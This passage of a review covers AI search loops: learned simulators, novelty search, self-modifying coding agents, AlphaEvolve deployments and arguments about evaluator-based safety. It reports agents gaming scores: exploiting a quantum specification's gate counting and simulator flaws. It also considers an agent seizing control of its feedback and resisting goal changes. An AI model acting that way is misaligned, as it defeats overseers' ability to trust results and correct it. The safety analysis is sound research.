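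In an early test by Quevedo, Liang and Yang, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025), the simulator preserved the ranking of controllers but had trouble with realistic contact between the robot and objects. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports a larger test, in which Google DeepMind's robotics team adapted its Veo video model and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight controllers on five tasks. The simulator ranked the controllers accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also predicted which changes to a scene would most harm one controller's performance. Unfamiliar objects did the most harm, and the correlation between predicted and real results across the changes tested was 0.86.

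The simulations also revealed dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team reproduced both mistakes with real props. However, the episodes lasted only eight seconds, people had to judge the videos, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

Papers on later simulators report even closer agreement. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 for eight controllers, in a comparison that took about 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six controllers over 540 trials, but its simulator received the controller's sequence of actions, apparently recorded in the real trial. That is an easier test, because a robot that misses an object in reality may move differently afterwards, and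 its recorded movements then reveal the failure.

High correlations are also easier to get when the controllers differ greatly. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953 on a single lifting task, using copies of one controller saved at different stages of its training. Two other video simulators correlated poorly on the same task.

A video simulator can misrank controllers in unfamiliar environments. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports a rank violation of 0.22 for one such simulator, while the paper's own simulations, built from real scenes, ranked the controllers accurately. On Libero, a popular benchmark that uses a hand-written simulator, nearly all the controllers succeeded 90% to 95% of the time, though their real-world performance ranged from poor to good.

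Some video simulators overestimate how often a robot succeeds. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes models that show a robot completing a task after it has failed to grasp the object. Based on a line fitted to those models' results, a controller that never succeeds would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. One that succeeds 1% of the time would appear to succeed nearly 10% of the time, so about nine in ten of its apparent successes would be false. Additional training on such failures cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator instead of real robots.

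These figures mostly measure agreement on a few controllers that existed before anyone tested them in the simulator. A search loop would generate thousands of new ones and keep those with the highest scores. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a review, warns that a simulator adjusted to familiar controllers may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. A correlation of 0.98 among eight controllers is therefore good evidence that the simulator can compare those eight, but much weaker evidence that it can pick the best of ten thousand. The experiments by Tian and colleagues show how much can change under that kind of selection.

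### How far simulation extends automatic checking

Learned simulators extend search beyond code and mathematics. They helped web agents choose better clicks and let a robot arm handle objects in laboratories where it had never worked. In both cases the program looked one action ahead, then observed the actual result. The evidence is much weaker for long plans that a program must commit to in advance, such as a construction schedule or a year's business strategy.

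Tasks that depend on other people are harder still, and none of these experiments measures how well a simulator predicts someone's reaction to an unusual request. Board games come closest, but in Go both players see the whole board and want opposite results. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. Suppose an agent uses a simulator to choose the best of a thousand emails asking a supplier for a discount. The reply depends on the supplier's stock and other offers, which the simulator has no data on. The chosen email may also have scored highest because it is unlike anything in the simulator's training data, which would make the predicted reply unreliable.

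A learned simulator is most practical as a first filter before real trials, like the early tests in AlphaEvolve that take little compute. Suppose a robotics team tests 1,000 controllers in the simulator and gives 80 real trials to each of the ten that score highest. If all ten turn out to exploit the same flaw in the simulator, the team has lost 800 trials, but it can use recordings of what really happened to retrain the simulator before the next search.

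## Experiments that search for novelty or interest instead of a fixed target

The loops described so far all aim at something people chose in advance, such as a faster program, a larger cap set or the scene in a goal photograph. They work best when the score rises as the search gets closer to the solution. Researchers in evolutionary computation call a score deceptive if following it leads the search away from the solution, as in the knapsack example. Some have responded by dropping the target and rewarding whatever is new.

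Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who later worked together on using language models to mutate programs, compare a deceptive score to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart. Escaping requires pushing the fingers together, which looks like a step backwards. According to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, more ambitious goals tend to produce less informative scores.

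### Rewarding new behaviour

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, introduced **novelty search**, an evolutionary algorithm that selects for unusual behaviour:

1. The program runs each candidate and records a description of what it did, such as the point where a robot stopped.
2. It finds the 15 most similar behaviours among the current population and an archive of past ones.
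3. The average distance to those 15 neighbours is the candidate's novelty score.
4. High scorers produce the next candidates, and any candidate whose score passes a threshold joins the archive.

The novelty score of a behaviour x is (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour and k is the number of neighbours. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from the three nearest earlier stopping points scores 2, while one that stops 10, 12 and 14 units away scores 12. The calculation does not use the distance to the goal.

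Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots that had to find their way through two mazes. An evolutionary algorithm produced the small neural networks that steered the robots. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and in the hard one the robot had to move well away from the goal before it could reach it. The researchers ran each method 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 candidates per run.

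| Method of selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| New stopping points | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 candidates on average, while selecting for closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, selecting for closeness did no better than selecting at random, because it kept favouring robots stuck in the nearest dead end. Novelty search gives a robot a low score for stopping in a dead end where several others have already stopped.

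In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a two-legged robot in a physics simulation. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when the score was the distance walked. A robot that starts to swing its legs usually falls over, so the distance score doesn't reward this movement, even though the robot will need it later to walk.

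Novelty search replaces the score that guides the search, but it still needs an ordinary evaluator to accept a solution. In the maze, the program checked whether each robot had reached the goal, and without that check the search would have had no signal to stop.

People also chose what counted as a difference in behaviour. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they stopped, which suits a maze. When they instead described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots at opposite ends of the maze could count as identical, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

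### Where novelty alone fails

Lehman and Stanley then removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could wander into unlimited empty space. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs, and selection for closeness to the goal solved it in 2. A robot could now earn a high novelty score by stopping at a slightly different point outside, without learning anything about the maze. In the closed maze, robots soon had to learn to avoid walls to reach anywhere new.

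Having many possible behaviours was not enough to cause the problem. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its route, vastly enlarging the space of behaviours, novelty search solved the closed maze about as quickly as before. They think this is because their algorithm starts with small networks and adds complexity gradually, so it tries simple behaviours first.

A loop that writes programs can keep producing new results indefinitely, but they may be worthless. For example, a program that prints random digits does something new every time it runs, but its output is useless. To be useful, a search for novelty needs some way to exclude worthless differences.

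### Open-endedness as novelty that an observer can learn from

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness to include that requirement. They call a system **open-ended** to an observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer studies the first t products and tries to predict a later one, number T. ℓ(t, T) is the expected prediction error.

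- The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is some still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). An observer who stops studying will always meet something harder to predict.
- It is learnable if, for every T and every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Studying more of the earlier products always makes a later one easier to predict.

A television that shows random static fails the first condition because the observer soon learns how static behaves, and after that it gets no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated random channels, it fails the second because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

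Hughes and colleagues represent interest through the observer's choice of error measure, which determines what features are worth predicting. Whether a system is open-ended therefore depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn the design principles.

Hughes and colleagues also allow systems to be open-ended up to a time limit, because no finite experiment can confirm a condition about every future product. One of their examples is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo kept surprising expert players, who could learn from its moves, but it did so only within Go. Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not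 open-ended, because an observer who had learned the dataset would eventually stop seeing anything new.

### Language models as judges of interest

Language models have learned from a huge amount of human writing, so they may have absorbed some sense of what people find interesting. *OMNI* (2023) uses this to choose training tasks for an agent. A robot that can push a block 10 centimetres can probably learn to push it 11, but it would gain little from doing so. A language model may be able to identify such tasks as uninteresting, which a program that measures only how fast the agent learns can't do.

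*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the idea to tasks that a model invents and writes as code. For each proposed task, the program retrieves the most similar tasks from an archive, and a second model call judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them. The design relies on judging being easier than generating, which is not always true when a model checks its own work.

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) applies a similar judge to artificial life, the study of simulations in which simple rules produce lifelike patterns. Its system, ASAL, uses a model trained on images and text to evaluate videos of the simulations. It can search for a pattern that the user describes, for simulations that keep producing new patterns, or for a varied set of simulations. The researchers report finding previously unseen "lifeforms" in two well-known simulations. *Guiding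 Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the system to ASAL++, in which a second model proposes each new target.

The lifeforms are real patterns that anyone can run, but whether they are interesting is a matter of judgement. A 2026 experiment compared such a judge with people. From 2008 to about 2016, visitors to the website Picbreeder bred images drawn by small neural networks, picking the ones they liked from a page of variants. They could publish the results for others to continue. Nobody set a target, and the archive eventually held thousands of images. When researchers later set some of these images as targets, evolving directly towards them failed.

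*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the visitors with models that can interpret images. The models tended to publish quickly and leave, so the researchers made them continue for 20 rounds per session. The table shows how varied the resulting archives were, measured from the images and from captions that another model wrote for them. Higher scores mean more variety.

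| Who chose the images | Spread of images | Spread of captions |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model, standard settings | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model with 1,000 different personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |

With standard settings, the model's archive was barely more varied than one built by random choices, although its images scored slightly better on a separate measure of how well they depict common objects. Giving the model many personalities increased the variety but also filled the archive with nondescript, noisy images. Like the robots outside the maze, such images can count as different under the software's measure without being interesting to a person.

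Earle and colleagues found the human archive more evocative and diverse, and noticed that people took bigger leaps. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye, a frog and a car, while a model reached its car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. These observations are the researchers' impressions of selected examples, and the small advantage over random choice is stronger evidence.

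### Automated reviewers

The AI Scientist, a system by Sakana AI and university researchers, uses a language model to propose ideas in machine learning, run experiments, and write and review papers. No program can calculate whether a paper is good, so another part of the system imitates a conference reviewer. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper on the first version, reports that this reviewer agreed with 70% of a conference's decisions on 500 papers.

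Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, tested a later version of the automatic reviewer that combines five reviews into one decision. They compared it with human reviewers from an experiment at a 2021 conference, using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that a reviewer judges correctly.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Bad papers accepted | Good papers rejected |
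|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.66 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated, papers from 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated, papers from 2025 | 0.66 | 52% | 17% |

The 2025 papers are the fairer test because they appeared after the model's training data ended. Yamada and colleagues describe the automated reviewer as comparable to people, which is true of its balanced accuracy, but it is a much weaker filter for a search loop because it accepts about half of the bad papers. If one paper in ten were good, about 15% of the papers it accepted would be good, compared with about 24% for the human reviewers. The human figures come from a different set of papers, so the comparison is rough.

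This affects the main trend Yamada and colleagues report, that newer base models and more computing produce better papers. The automated reviewer also scored those papers, and a model that writes more convincingly could raise the scores without doing better research.

They also had outside reviewers judge the papers. People picked the three most promising and, with the organisers' consent, submitted them to a workshop on the limits of deep learning. The human reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored above the acceptance threshold, and the researchers withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, or about two out of every three. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

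Some research systems use measurable results instead of reviews. According to the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), the DeepScientist system generated about 5,000 ideas for three AI tasks, tested about 1,100 and made progress with 21. It used more than 20,000 hours of graphics processor time.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most useful changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. It then repeats these steps 80 times:

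1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high benchmark scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The resulting child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
4. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

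MAP-Elites keeps only the best candidate of each kind, but this archive keeps every working agent. That helped, because the best agent on SWE-bench, the set of real software faults, had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. A version that always modified its latest agent did worse, as did one in which the original agent made all the modifications.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive like the one in novelty search and spreads its attempts across many agents, but it selects them on a benchmark and never measures novelty. People also set fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rates an agent by all its descendants. In another, described in *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can also rewrite the procedure by which they modify themselves, though people still wrote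 the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

Critics object that program search is open-ended only within limits that people set. The results of Gideoni and colleagues support this, since changing the permitted form of a solution helped far more than searching within the original form. Hughes and colleagues likewise note that FunSearch works in a specific domain and that nobody has yet made code evolution general. But limits can also make novelty useful. Novelty search in the maze needed the outer walls, and Hughes and colleagues point out that the rules of Go made AlphaGo's search tractable.

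### Have these systems outperformed their base models?

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides the best evidence, because Zhang and colleagues tested its agents outside the setting in which they evolved. The second benchmark, Polyglot, contains programming tasks in several languages. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, evolved on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
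| The same agent with o3-mini as its model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| The same agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, evolved on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The fifth row is the most convincing, because that search never used Polyglot and the evolved agent still solved twice as many tasks. The first and fourth rows probably make the system look better than it is, because its search used some of the same tasks. When the search did use Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided it, about seven points more than on the full benchmark.

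The language model didn't change during the search, so the gains came from the scaffold. The evolved agents use some familiar techniques, such as viewing a file by line numbers, or making several attempts at a task and asking a model to pick the best. Extra attempts use extra computing, which may explain part of the improvement. The starting agent was deliberately simple, and the best evolved agent only matched the leading human-built open-source agent for SWE-bench. The experiment shows that a loop can find a good scaffold by itself, but not that it can find a better one than people can build. Zhang and colleagues say that the underlying model inherently limits their system, and the same scaffold helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet four times as much as o3-mini.

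The other systems offer weaker evidence on this question. Independent human judges reviewed papers from The AI Scientist, but nobody submitted papers that the same model wrote without the system. Picbreeder and ASAL have no agreed measure of success for comparing a loop with its base model. The maze results show clearly that searching for novelty can work better than following a misleading score, but they come from small neural networks and a task with an exact test for success.

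### Can people predict and steer such a search?

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, asked whether people can control a search whose purpose is to produce things they did not expect. The difficulty follows from the definition of open-endedness, under which an observer who stops learning finds the system's products harder and harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues call such systems "increasingly unpredictable by design". *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that the usual methods for aligning AI with human values assume an explicit objective. An open-ended system has no fixed objective, and guidance that worked early in the search may later fail.

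One reply relies on learnability. Hughes and colleagues argue that a system whose products people can't understand is no longer open-ended for human observers, and that nobody should want to build one. They suggest designing systems that explain their discoveries, bring unexpected ones to people's attention and let people steer. These are sensible design goals, but defining open-endedness this way does not restrain a running system. People may also understand a discovery only after the system has acted on it.

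To contain their agents, Zhang and colleagues ran them in isolated environments with time limits, restricted them to changing their own code, and kept a record of every version. They found no harmful behaviour. These precautions suit a system that edits a coding agent, but would be harder to maintain for one that has to act in the outside world to make discoveries.

They also suggest adding safety to the evaluation so that the search favours safer agents. That would bring back a fixed target for at least part of the search, and agents could exploit gaps in the safety score. According to Hughes and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system towards an objective without losing its open-endedness.

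## Results from production and research use

Companies that use search loops in production give them a fixed target and a score that a computer can calculate. In the best-documented case, Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve one short function in the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google then deployed the new function across its whole fleet.

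### Google's data-centre scheduler

Every job needs both processor capacity and memory, so a machine with no free memory can't accept another job even if half its processors are idle. Engineers call this idle capacity stranded. Google's scheduler, Borg, first finds the machines that have room for a job and can run it. A scoring function then ranks them, and Borg sends the job to the top one, subject to some other objectives.

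AlphaEvolve started from the scoring function that Google was already using and arrived at

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The sum m/c + c/m is lowest when c and m are equal, so the function favours machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate.

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. If the machine instead has 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free, m is 0.125 and the score is about −4.9. Placing the job on the second machine would leave 56 gigabytes of memory free but only 2 cores to use it.

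During the search, a simulator scored each candidate function on historical records of Google's workloads and capacity. The highest-scoring function then beat the existing one on recent workloads that the search had not used. After the rollout, measurements across the fleet agreed with the simulator. The new function recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have been stranded. Google said in May 2025 that it had been using the function for more than a year, according to Qubit's *Hatékonyabbá tette a Google szervereit az AlphaEvolve* (2025), which relays a report in Nature.

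The evolved function can't assign a job to a machine that lacks room for it, because Borg excludes such machines before scoring starts. A bad function would waste capacity but not break the scheduler's basic rules. Engineers can also read the whole evolved function, which is seven lines long. Novikov and colleagues say they preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because code is easier to debug and predict, and partly because the function performed better.

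The 0.7% is Google's own figure. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether some machines kept the old function for comparison, which would have separated the new function's effect from other changes in the fleet. The outside scientists quoted in Qubit were impressed by the method but could not check the figure. It is also unclear how much a few engineers could have improved the old function in the same time.

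### Faster training and a simpler circuit

Google also used AlphaEvolve on a kernel (a small, heavily used program) that multiplies matrices during the training of its Gemini models. The kernel splits large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip, its memory and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the tile size. The evaluator timed each rule on real chips, using half of a collection of matrix shapes that Google's developers needed in practice. The other half was held out for testing.

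The evolved rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule that experts had designed, and it shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The kernel therefore took up only about 5% of training time, which is roughly the most that any speedup of it could have saved. Novikov and colleagues also report that the work took days instead of several months of engineering.

The third result is weaker. AlphaEvolve rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit for Google's TPU chips to remove some unnecessary bits, and the chip's designers confirmed that the new version was correct. But the software Google uses later in the design process independently found the same saving, so the finished chip might have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

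For both the scheduler and the tiling rule, scoring a candidate took little compute, and the researchers had realistic data left over for a held-out test. The surrounding software also kept the results correct whatever AlphaEvolve wrote. Without that safeguard, a loop that rewards speed can favour code that skips part of the work. The tiling rule changes only how the kernel divides up a multiplication, so no rule could score well by skipping some of it.

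In another project, Novikov and colleagues had no such protection. They let AlphaEvolve edit the low-level code that a compiler had produced for attention, the operation that the AVO agent later sped up on NVIDIA's chips, and a careless edit could change the answers. The evaluator compared every candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. The attention code ran 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster. The researchers present this as a demonstration of what future compilers might do and don't report that Google deployed the code.

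### Commercial uses

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published a list of further uses at Google and elsewhere:

- Google's database Spanner now writes 20% less data to storage for each request.
- A model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing makes 30% fewer mistakes in detecting genetic variants.
- The logistics company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4%, which saves more than 15,000 kilometres a year.

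These figures come from Google and its customers, and the list contains no failures. Some also describe small projects. If the two FM Logistic figures refer to the same routes, those routes total about 145,000 kilometres a year, or 400 a day, which a few lorries could cover.

The list also quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, on an AlphaEvolve circuit that he calls "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPU. It is unclear whether he means the circuit described in 2025. If so, his praise is hard to reconcile with the earlier account, which described a simple rewrite that other tools also found.

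Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*). Customers have to write the evaluator themselves, so the service is useful only to those who can measure what they want, and the reliability of the results depends on how well they write it.

### Trials by systems researchers

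Nobody outside Google can check the results from its fleet, but a group at the University of California, Berkeley, has tested similar loops on similar problems. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran searches on 11 problems in networking, databases and other computer systems, mostly using OpenEvolve. A typical search took a few hours and cost less than $20, not counting the hours or days people spent preparing the prompt and evaluator.

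One problem was to finish a job by a deadline as cheaply as possible with the help of spot instances, cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones but can disappear at any moment. The best published policy takes any available spot instance whenever the job is behind schedule, so it can lose a lot of time moving between machines that soon disappear. OpenEvolve's policy tracks how stable the supply has recently been and waits for a better machine if there is time to spare. It increased savings by 7% on average and met every deadline. The search used 30% of the recorded workloads, but the researchers calculated the 7% average on all of them, so the test was only partly held out.

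In another case, OpenEvolve sped up a program that spreads the work of a large language model across graphics processors. The public version took 540 milliseconds and an unpublished one from a leading AI company took 19.6 milliseconds. OpenEvolve's version took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. The models probably had no access to the unpublished version, so they are unlikely to have copied it. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper's text gives a fivefold speed-up, its summary table a twofold one, and a later paper by the same group a thirteenfold one.

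Other searches did no better than people. On one scheduling problem for databases, OpenEvolve only rediscovered the best published method, which the researchers suspect the model had learned in training. Another search found a way to compress a model's weights about as much as the existing method does, but the compressed model predicted text 14.2% worse.

The later paper, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is a better test because it reports averages. The researchers ran three open-source systems, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, three times on each of ten problems, with the same number of iterations. GEPA has a model describe what went wrong before it writes the next version. The table gives average scores with GPT-5 on five of the problems.

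| Problem | Better score | Human design | OpenEvolve | GEPA | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing network measurements | Higher | 0.822 | 0.930 | 0.916 | 0.923 |
| Ordering database transactions | Higher | 2,724.8 | 4,238.6 | 3,752.5 | 4,090.0 |
| Spot instances in one region | Lower | 101.7 | 112.7 | 99.1 | 107.2 |
| Moving data between clouds | Lower | 626.2 | 926.9 | 689.9 | 954.8 |
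| Organising a team of AI agents | Higher | 0.380 | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.271 |

With GPT-5, all three systems beat the human design on five of the ten problems, including the first two in the table, but none did on the last two. OpenEvolve's earlier success with spot instances also did not recur on average, although it had only 100 iterations this time instead of 400. The paper's summary still lists the 7% improvement that the first study reported for the team of agents, but the averages don't support it.

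Most of these scores come from simulators, because the real systems are too slow to test and often too large to fit in a prompt. Cheng and colleagues warn that the solutions are "only as strong as their evaluators". Google could check its simulator against the fleet, but most of the Berkeley programs have not yet been checked against real systems.

### Quantum algorithms with formal proofs

Many useful quantum algorithms can't yet be tested by running them, because they need far larger quantum computers than exist and ordinary computers can't simulate them. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, used proofs instead. Researchers at Google wrote a Lean specification of what a program must compute, with blanks for the program, the computing resources it needs, and the proofs of both. Teams of agents running on Gemini 4 filled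 in the blanks, and a separate verifier checked each submission against a locked copy of the specification.

For most of the problems, resource use was measured as the number of qubits, a quantum computer's units of memory, multiplied by the number of T gates, which are resource-intensive operations on machines with error correction. Compared with earlier designs, the agents reduced the resources needed for a fusion research simulation by a factor of 11.8, for a photochemistry simulation by 8.2, and for a simulation of a drug-processing enzyme by 2.5.

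The fusion program repeats one basic step many times. The number of steps depends on an upper bound on the strength of the interactions between particles, and the earlier design set that bound high enough to cover physically impossible arrangements. At most two electrons can occupy the same point, and the agents found a way to stop more crowded arrangements from raising the bound. The program then needed 12.8 times fewer steps, though each step took 1.42 times as many T gates. It also needed 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650.

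The largest gain was a 290-fold reduction in the resources needed for a routine that calculates the arcsine, but formal proof contributed little to it. The agents achieved a reduction of about 260-fold by testing a restricted kind of circuit that is easy to simulate, which took seconds. Lifting the restriction and using proofs reduced the resources by a further 11%. The 290-fold figure is also relative to a design from 2018. For the enzyme, the researchers first roughly halved the published resource requirement by adding more recent improvements from the literature, so the factor of 2.5 is a cautious estimate.

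Proofs did not stop the agents from exploiting the score. Some submissions lowered the official cost without improving the circuit because of how a specification counted one type of gate, so the researchers had to revise the specification. The proofs also do not cover the older designs, so each reduction depends on the researchers' calculation of the earlier cost.

Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) notes that the figures are Google's own and that the company's announcement mentions no independent evaluation. Outsiders can check these figures more easily than the data-centre figures, though, because Google has published the specifications and verified programs. Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) reports that the team has not demonstrated any performance on quantum hardware. Shirobokov and colleagues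 acknowledge that the scientific simulations still need far more resources than the first error-corrected machines will have.

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had designed, with almost no human help, quantum circuits better than the best published ones, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026). Anthropic also claims that one change cut the resources needed for the most demanding step of an optimisation algorithm by a factor of about 12.

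### Research without an automatic score

A research loop without an outside evaluator can produce mostly wrong answers. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that checks its own mathematics, screened 700 Erdős problems. People could clearly grade 200 of its answers, of which 137 were wrong and only 13 (6.5%) were useful, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*.

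If Aletheia's checker accepted all 200 answers, more than two-thirds of the answers it accepted were wrong. People had to grade about 15 answers for every useful one. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their proof-searching agent on Erdős problems, Lean rejected the invalid proofs, so mathematicians only had to judge whether the few resolved statements expressed what Erdős meant.

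## Arguments about safety: is an explicit evaluator a goal people can inspect?

Anyone who sets up a search loop has to write down what counts as success. For the scheduler, Google's engineers supplied a simulator of their data centres, and for the Erdős problems, mathematicians supplied statements in Lean. People could read both before the search began and correct any mistakes they noticed. Some researchers think this makes such systems easier to control than an AI agent that acquires its goals in training.

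Developers of trained agents also write down a score, which they use as a reward during training, but the finished agent acts without it. Its decisions depend on billions of numerical weights set by training. Nobody can reliably read a goal from those weights, so developers have to infer it from behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent may fail to adopt the intended goal even if its developers specified it correctly. For example, an agent rewarded through human feedback might learn to take control of the feedback.

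In a loop with a fixed model, the evaluator scores every candidate. If the evaluator's author adds a penalty for memory use, the loop applies it to the next candidate without retraining. Users of AlphaEvolve can keep the evaluator outside the blocks of code that the model may change. They can limit search pressure by generating fewer candidates or using a quantilizer.

### Drexler's alternative to a single agent

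The Oxford researcher Eric Drexler made a broader argument of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He described AI as a collection of services that perform tasks, whereas earlier work had mostly pictured a superintelligent system as a mind pursuing goals.

In a later essay, Drexler calls his design an "open agency", meaning an organisation whose workings people can see. Suppose a company wants to build a factory. Several models receive the goal as a prompt and draft different plans, and independent critics compare them. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while monitors report problems so that people can revise the plan. Drexler thinks a single agent is fine for driving a car or playing a board game, where one person would make quick decisions alone.

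He gives several reasons why this should be safer. An agent that pursues a goal may resist having it changed, whereas a user can replace a prompt. The planner has to write its plan down because another component will carry it out, and critics can reject a plan that is poorly explained. Time and budget limits also leave less room for an open-ended pursuit of power.

A search loop separates proposing from selecting in the same way, but it often has one score instead of many independent critics, and it can make thousands of selections before a person looks at anything. It therefore gets only part of the protection Drexler describes.

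Drexler's division of labour also doesn't limit the ability of any component, since he says that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any or all of the roles. This answers the complaint that his design only works with weak AI, but a very capable planner could still write a plan whose flaw the critics miss. In a comment published in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 208*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo says that he expects unified systems instead of Drexler's modular ones. Drexler assumes that dangerous agents may appear, and claims only that separate roles make imperfect safety methods more effective and failures less catastrophic. According to *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, he doesn't sufficiently explore when people might still want agents.

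### Guarantees from a model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want more than a readable target. They want a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a reliable bound on the chance that the system breaks the specification in that world model.

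One of their examples is translating a program from C to Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to avoid certain kinds of security fault. The world model covers the inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. A language model writes the translation, and the guarantee doesn't depend on how that model was trained.

The idea is linked to Drexler's. David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, had drafted a similar plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He later replaced it with a programme called Safeguarded AI, which he still considers an open agency architecture.

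Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to check. Informal testing is level 1 and a standard set of tests is level 2. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has not covered. A trained black-box simulator, such as those that help web agents and robots plan, is only a level 1 world model. By these standards, most evaluators in current search loops provide little assurance about safety, even when they are good enough to find a faster program.

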